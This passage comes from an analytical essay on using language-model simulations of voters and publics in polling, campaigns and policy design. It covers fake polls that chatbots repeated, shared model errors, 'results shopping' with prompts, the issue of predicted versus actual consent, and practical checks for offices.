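In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to the common practice of checking a model against known results and then using it alone on related questions. They accept this for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, because success on old questions cannot rule out a systematic error on a new one. They cite experiments by Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant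 effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

A pollster can use old surveys to decide how many interviews each question in a new survey should get. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a simple model to predict, from a question's wording, how much variance would remain after making the best use of the language model's predictions. They then gave each question a number of interviews proportional to the square root of that variance. If the remaining variance is 0.04 on one question and 0.16 on another, the first gets 200 of 600 interviews and the second gets 400. The total squared error is then 10% lower than with an even split.

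The full procedure reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% on the two datasets, compared with an ordinary survey. Using the predictions with interviews spread evenly reduced it by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the gain came from deciding how to allocate the interviews. That decision probably doesn't require synthetic respondents. In the digital-twin data, the variance left after using the predictions was nearly the same as the variance of people's answers (0.106 against 0.110 on average), so a pollster could get much the same benefit by asking more people the questions that divide them most.

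## What happens when policy is designed on predicted reactions

A model's predictions are safest to use when combined with real people's answers, but some organisations that use simulated publics rely on the predictions alone. Campaigns and advocacy groups have started to plan around simulated voters, and governments could do the same when designing policy.

### Who uses simulated publics

Election campaigns are the clearest case. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes two products that Republican strategists used before the midterm elections. The company Aaru's product builds pools of simulated voters that a campaign can question about a candidate, an issue or an advertisement. MiroFish lets operatives load in polls and news stories and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect voters. Users praised Aaru's speed, low price and realistic mix of voters,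 but there seems to be no published evidence that the simulations won anyone votes.

Democrats have been slower to use AI of any kind. In a trade association's survey of 213 political consultants (AAPC, 2026), nearly six in ten said they used AI daily, but that figure doesn't show how many simulate voters.

Companies and investors expect the market to grow. Silver Bulletin reports a $1 billion valuation for Aaru. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) notes that Qualtrics, a large survey software company, now lets clients combine synthetic and human panels. These announcements are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the products are accurate.

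In *Marginal Moments*, the polling company Ipsos tried five AI personas during a British general election campaign. After reading local candidates' statements, four switched to a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred. Real voters are seldom so easy to persuade. Ipsos recommends personas mainly for early creative work.

The best-documented policy case comes from the United States, where the think tank Heartland Forward published the results of an Aaru simulation about deaths in pregnancy and childbirth in March 2026. According to its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), 78.8% of Americans supported more federal funding, 75.7% supported longer Medicaid coverage after birth, and 79.2% supported paid maternity leave from employers. Heartland Forward disclosed that Aaru had simulated the individuals, but claimed that the method was free of traditional polling's problems, such as bias.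 In its announcement, it described the simulation as "surveying" adults, and its president said it was now clear that the public was ready for action.

The Axios story *Olivia Walton* (2026) then repeated one of the findings, that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios later added that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht used the case to attack silicon sampling in general, objecting that no people were involved in producing the opinions.

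The simulation may have been roughly right about the policies. In July the same campaign paid for a survey of 1,001 real registered voters, and Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 proposals had at least 80% support. The survey's questions differed from the simulation's, so the survey can't confirm the simulated percentages.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a government choosing a policy because a simulation predicted that the public would support it. Canada and Britain have used language models to sort real consultation replies, and the European Commission's research service published a report on simulated populations in 2023.

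### What pollsters' organisations accept

The main American polling organisations refuse to treat simulated answers as public opinion. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys", though Pew uses AI for tasks such as sorting written answers into categories. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, gives its position in the title *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Verian, a social research company, says it will keep using real people's answers, especially for research that informs public policy.

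The June 2026 code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) defines respondents as human beings and excludes synthetic responses and digital twins. An earlier draft, *Proposed Code for member review* (AAPOR, 2026), also reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, a rule that Heartland Forward's title would have broken.

Apart from Pew, a nonprofit funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, these organisations sell surveys of real people or represent those who conduct them, so they have an interest in the matter. Their rules about labels are still easy to defend, because a reader can't judge a number without knowing whether real people were surveyed.

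### When a party may simulate a focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives political parties the most detailed guidance on simulated focus groups. Its advice depends on what the focus group is for. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking to one another, the paper rules out simulation even when the stakes are low, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and lose minority views. If the party wants to compare a few messages or see how voters might react to an attack, simulation is acceptable, but the requirements are stricter when an error would have more serious consequences.

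| Stakes | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | A rough shortlist of ideas | Personas from a prompt alone |
| Limited and reversible | Scheduling, draft answers to common questions | Simulated voters built on real data, with a quick check against real people |
| High | Paid advertising, choosing which voters to target | The same check, then live groups or experiments before anything goes out |

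The division fits the evidence from survey experiments, in which models ranked changes well but misjudged the size of their effects. Novelli and colleagues are less clear about the middle level. Their general rule allows grounded simulations there, but in their worked example they have the party use live focus groups.

In that example, simulated voters rank a party's three messages, with A first, B second and C last. Real swing voters then prefer B. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence that the rules work. It also shows a gap in the rules, because the party appears to drop C without showing it to any real voter.

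Novelli and colleagues also expect that staff who seldom run real focus groups will gradually lose the ability to interpret them. This is plausible, but they rely on research about automation in general and have no data on parties. They concede that a party that never ran focus groups might gain from simulating them.

They would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, finding messages that discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The first ban would be hard to apply because parties also study their opponents' voters to win them over.

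### Popular proposals that nobody tests

Suppose an office has 100 proposals, of which 50 would be popular, and a model correctly classifies 80% of each kind. The office goes ahead with the ones the model predicts will be popular. It will find out that 10 of these are unpopular when people object, but nobody will find out that it also shelved 10 popular proposals.

The track record the office can see may even improve as the model gets worse at finding popular proposals. The table compares this model with a more pessimistic one that is also right 80 times out of 100.

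| | Balanced model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, taken forward | 40 | 30 |
| Popular, shelved | 10 | 20 |
| Unpopular, taken forward | 10 | 0 |
| Unpopular, shelved | 40 | 50 |
| Success rate the office sees | 80% | 100% |

With the pessimistic model, every proposal that reaches the public succeeds, so the office has no reason to doubt the model. Something similar happened in the Swiss replay, where Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and all three passed. A party that had put forward only the proposals Grok voted for would have won every vote, but it would also have dropped 19 proposals that voters accepted.

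Politicians already reject ideas on a hunch, though, and those errors are just as invisible. A model also lets an office consider more ideas. If staff have time to assess only 20 of the 100 proposals, even perfect judgement would find only about ten popular ones, compared with 40 for the balanced model. Whether models identify popular proposals better than hunches do is an open question, because testing it would mean polling people on the rejected ideas too.

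An office can do this on a small scale. If it picks 10 of the balanced model's 50 shelved proposals at random and polls people on them, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that is popular.

### Forecasts that change the vote

A published forecast can influence the vote it is about. Suppose 52% of a town's voters support closing the main street to cars, but a published forecast puts support at 44%. A tenth of the supporters decide the vote is lost and stay at home, while all the opponents vote. The proposal then fails with 49.4% of the vote. The forecast is about 5 points off and right about the result, but if it had not been published, it would have been 8 points off and wrong about the result.

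Two cases of fabricated polls in 2026 offer some evidence on this. Because the figures were invented, any effect must have come from their publication and not from the opinions they claimed to measure. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the case of Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan Democrat who later left a primary race. McMorrow said that fundraising "dried up" and reporters began asking about dropping out after a firm called Wedgewood Polls published a fake poll with McMorrow in single digits. This is one candidate's account, and donations might have fallen anyway.

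The other case gives mixed evidence. A firm called Median Strategies invented two polls that summer. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited one as a sign of momentum. The other put David Crowley 23 points behind in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but he won by half a point.

Ordinary polls can also discourage donors and voters, so this problem is not unique to language models. A forecast that is kept private can't discourage voters directly, but it could still affect them through what politicians say. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the campaign researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public as fact. Heartland Forward's announcement came close to this when it cited simulated opinion as proof that the public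 was ready.

### False data in the inputs

Models that forecast votes rely heavily on published polls, and the polling firm Wedgewood is an example of how easily false polls can be included. Wedgewood appeared in June 2026 and published polls on closely watched races until October. The New York Times and Silver Bulletin both included them, and *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that they also entered averages used by CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill. Nobody has said that Wedgewood used AI to invent its numbers.

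Some of these organisations had vetted Wedgewood. The Times asked who the pollsters were, how they found respondents and who paid. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling before. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) recounts that the fraud came out only after Wedgewood sent the site its raw data in October. The firm admitted that it had fabricated nearly everything when asked about the results of the site's investigation, which cost about $900.

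By then, chatbots were repeating Wedgewood's figures. Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting answers from seven AI and search services to common questions about 63 races. Its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), found Wedgewood figures in 869 of 151,872 answers, covering 15 races. Copilot repeated them most often (298 answers), followed by ChatGPT (258) and Claude (147), while Gemini did so in 13. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. They mostly cited respectable-looking sites that list or average polls.

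These answers were under 0.6% of the total, though many of the questions may not have called for a poll. The immediate harm was probably small, too. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew finding that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

False data would matter more in a small vote. A poll that is wrong by 10 points moves an average of ten polls by 1 point, but it moves an average of two polls by 5. A town's vote about its main street might have no real polls, and the only one a model could find might be a fake posted by someone with an interest in the result.

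Fake polls mislead people too, and human readers did not detect this one for four months. With a real poll, an investigator can ask for the individual answers and check them, which is how FiftyPlusOne caught the fraud. If a forecast draws on hundreds of web pages, the investigator would first have to trace each figure to its source.

### One model, many offices

Suppose 20 towns are each considering the same popular proposal, and each asks a different adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the advisers err independently, about four towns will wrongly shelve it, but they can learn from the rest, which will try it. If all 20 towns instead rely on one equally accurate model, there is a one-in-five chance that they all shelve the proposal, leaving no town to show that the model was wrong.

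Models from different companies can share errors too. Every model Shor and colleagues tested had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model barely reduced Verasight's errors. Models can also share errors because they pick up the same false figures, as seven services from several companies did in the Wedgewood case.

But models disagree widely, as the six that simulated the Makerfield by-election did, so 20 towns using different models and prompts wouldn't all make the same mistake. Offices that rely on ordinary polls share errors too, as the polls' shared error in 2026 showed. The danger is greatest if many councils buy the same product with the same default settings, which is how small offices usually buy software.

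### Choosing the prompt that gives the right answer

Novelli and colleagues use the term "results shopping" for running simulations until one gives the preferred result. This is easy to do because small changes to the prompt, such as reordering a persona's traits or neutrally rewording the background text, can change which side appears to be ahead.

Suppose real support for a plan is 46%, and different reasonable prompts give estimates that average 46% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run has a 9% chance of showing a majority. An official who tries ten prompts has a 62% chance of seeing a majority in one or more of them, and with 20 prompts the chance is 85%. This can happen without dishonesty, because an official who expects a majority may take 46% as a sign that the prompt needs work, and stop adjusting it at 51%.

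Relationships between answers are unreliable too. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a campaign practitioner's essay, cites Bisbee and colleagues' finding that 48% of the relationships in their synthetic data differed significantly from those in the human data, and that nearly a third of the ones that differed ran in the opposite direction. An official using such data to find a group that favours a plan would have a good chance of choosing one that doesn't actually favour it.

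People can pick the results that suit them from real polls too. In the July survey on maternal health, 77% of voters said it needed to improve, and 86% said so after hearing some facts. An advocate could quote either number. Novelli and colleagues mention that people in Britain's Labour Party have leaked focus-group findings selectively. The main difference is that 20 real polls would use up a campaign's research budget, while 20 simulations take an afternoon.

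Simulations have one advantage over focus groups, which can't be rerun. Anyone with the prompt and the same version of the model can repeat a simulation with small changes and see whether the result holds.

### Predicted consent

The last objection would apply even to a perfect model. If a patient is awake, a doctor who is 95% sure the patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Predicting the answer correctly doesn't give the doctor permission, because permission comes from the patient actually agreeing. Likewise, a council that correctly predicts that residents would accept a plan has not obtained their acceptance.

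Being consulted also matters to people for reasons other than the result. Residents may learn something and change their minds, or find it easier to accept a decision they opposed. A simulated consultation can't have either effect, because residents take no part in it.

Replacing a poll with a model's predictions seems acceptable for ordinary decisions, such as the price of parking. Elected officials act on guesses about public opinion every day, usually without objection, because their authority comes from the election. A poll of 1,000 people isn't the consent of a city of 50,000, so replacing it with a model loses information but not consent. Predictions are not an acceptable substitute where the law, or a promise, entitles people to be heard. An American agency that has to invite comments on a proposed rule, for example, could not meet that duty by generating them.

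### The case for using simulations

Consulting real people also has serious weaknesses. A focus group usually has six to ten people, takes weeks to organise, and attracts those with time to spare, such as retirees and students. A simulation takes hours and costs little. Novelli and colleagues add that simulation may reduce the need to collect people's political opinions, though detailed digital twins require a lot of personal data.

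Because models answer quickly, a campaign can ask follow-up questions. The Harvard Ash Center gives the example of asking about male voters, then about married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who lost a job in the last recession. No affordable poll would reach enough of those men. The centre expects AI to match human political experts in many cases, and experts are a more realistic comparison for a campaign's daily decisions than a good survey. However, models have the least information about such narrow groups, and nobody can check their predictions about them.

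Polls have also become more like simulations. Few people answer them now, so pollsters rely on statistical models to make their samples resemble the public. Morris (2026) notes in *All polls are models now* that Pew weights its panel by a dozen variables, even after spending heavily to recruit a representative panel. This weakens any claim that polls simply measure opinion. But weighting adjusts answers that people gave. Morris and colleagues call synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements" because a purely synthetic sample has no such answers to adjust.

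Simulation makes most sense for a body that would otherwise consult nobody. A small council with no research budget may hear only from a developer's lawyers and the few residents who attend meetings. Asking a model what tenants or night-shift workers might object to could improve the first draft of a proposal, even though the model will miss some of their reasons. A council that already runs a good consultation would lose by replacing it with the same simulation, though the low price will tempt it too.

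### Checks

A forward test, which compares predictions made in advance with the actual results, is the most useful check for an office that makes many predictions. Staff should record the model and prompt with each prediction, and keep the prediction private until the vote or consultation is over so that it can't affect the result. They should also test a random share of the proposals that the model predicts will fail. Otherwise the record will leave out proposals that would have succeeded, which are the errors that matter most to the people who drafted those proposals.

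The office can guard against results shopping by fixing the prompt and the number of runs in advance and keeping every result. Novelli and colleagues recommend having different teams commission and interpret a simulation, giving someone the power to demand a rerun or a human focus group, and having outsiders audit high-stakes uses. A small council couldn't afford all of this, but it could at least publish its prompt.

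People who see a simulated result secondhand also need to know that it was simulated. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation in its document, but the first version of the Axios story left it out. A label in the same sentence as the figure, such as "in a computer simulation, 79% supported", is less likely to be left out than a note on methods. The task force behind *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) has produced a disclosure tool for researchers. FiftyPlusOne goes further and excludes synthetic polls from its averages, which also prevents one model's output from being fed into other models as if it were a poll.

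A close vote calls for asking real people. Verasight's synthetic Senate forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin. If errors of that size follow a normal distribution around zero, a predicted 5-point win will be a defeat 27% of the time, and a predicted 15-point win about 4% of the time. Polls with an error of 6.4 points would still be wrong about the 5-point win 22% of the time, so a poll alone may not settle who will win either.

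The size of the predicted majority matters much less when a plan affects people's rights. If closing the main street would remove the only parking that lets some residents reach the clinic, the council should consult those residents, even if a reliable forecast shows 70% of voters supporting the plan.
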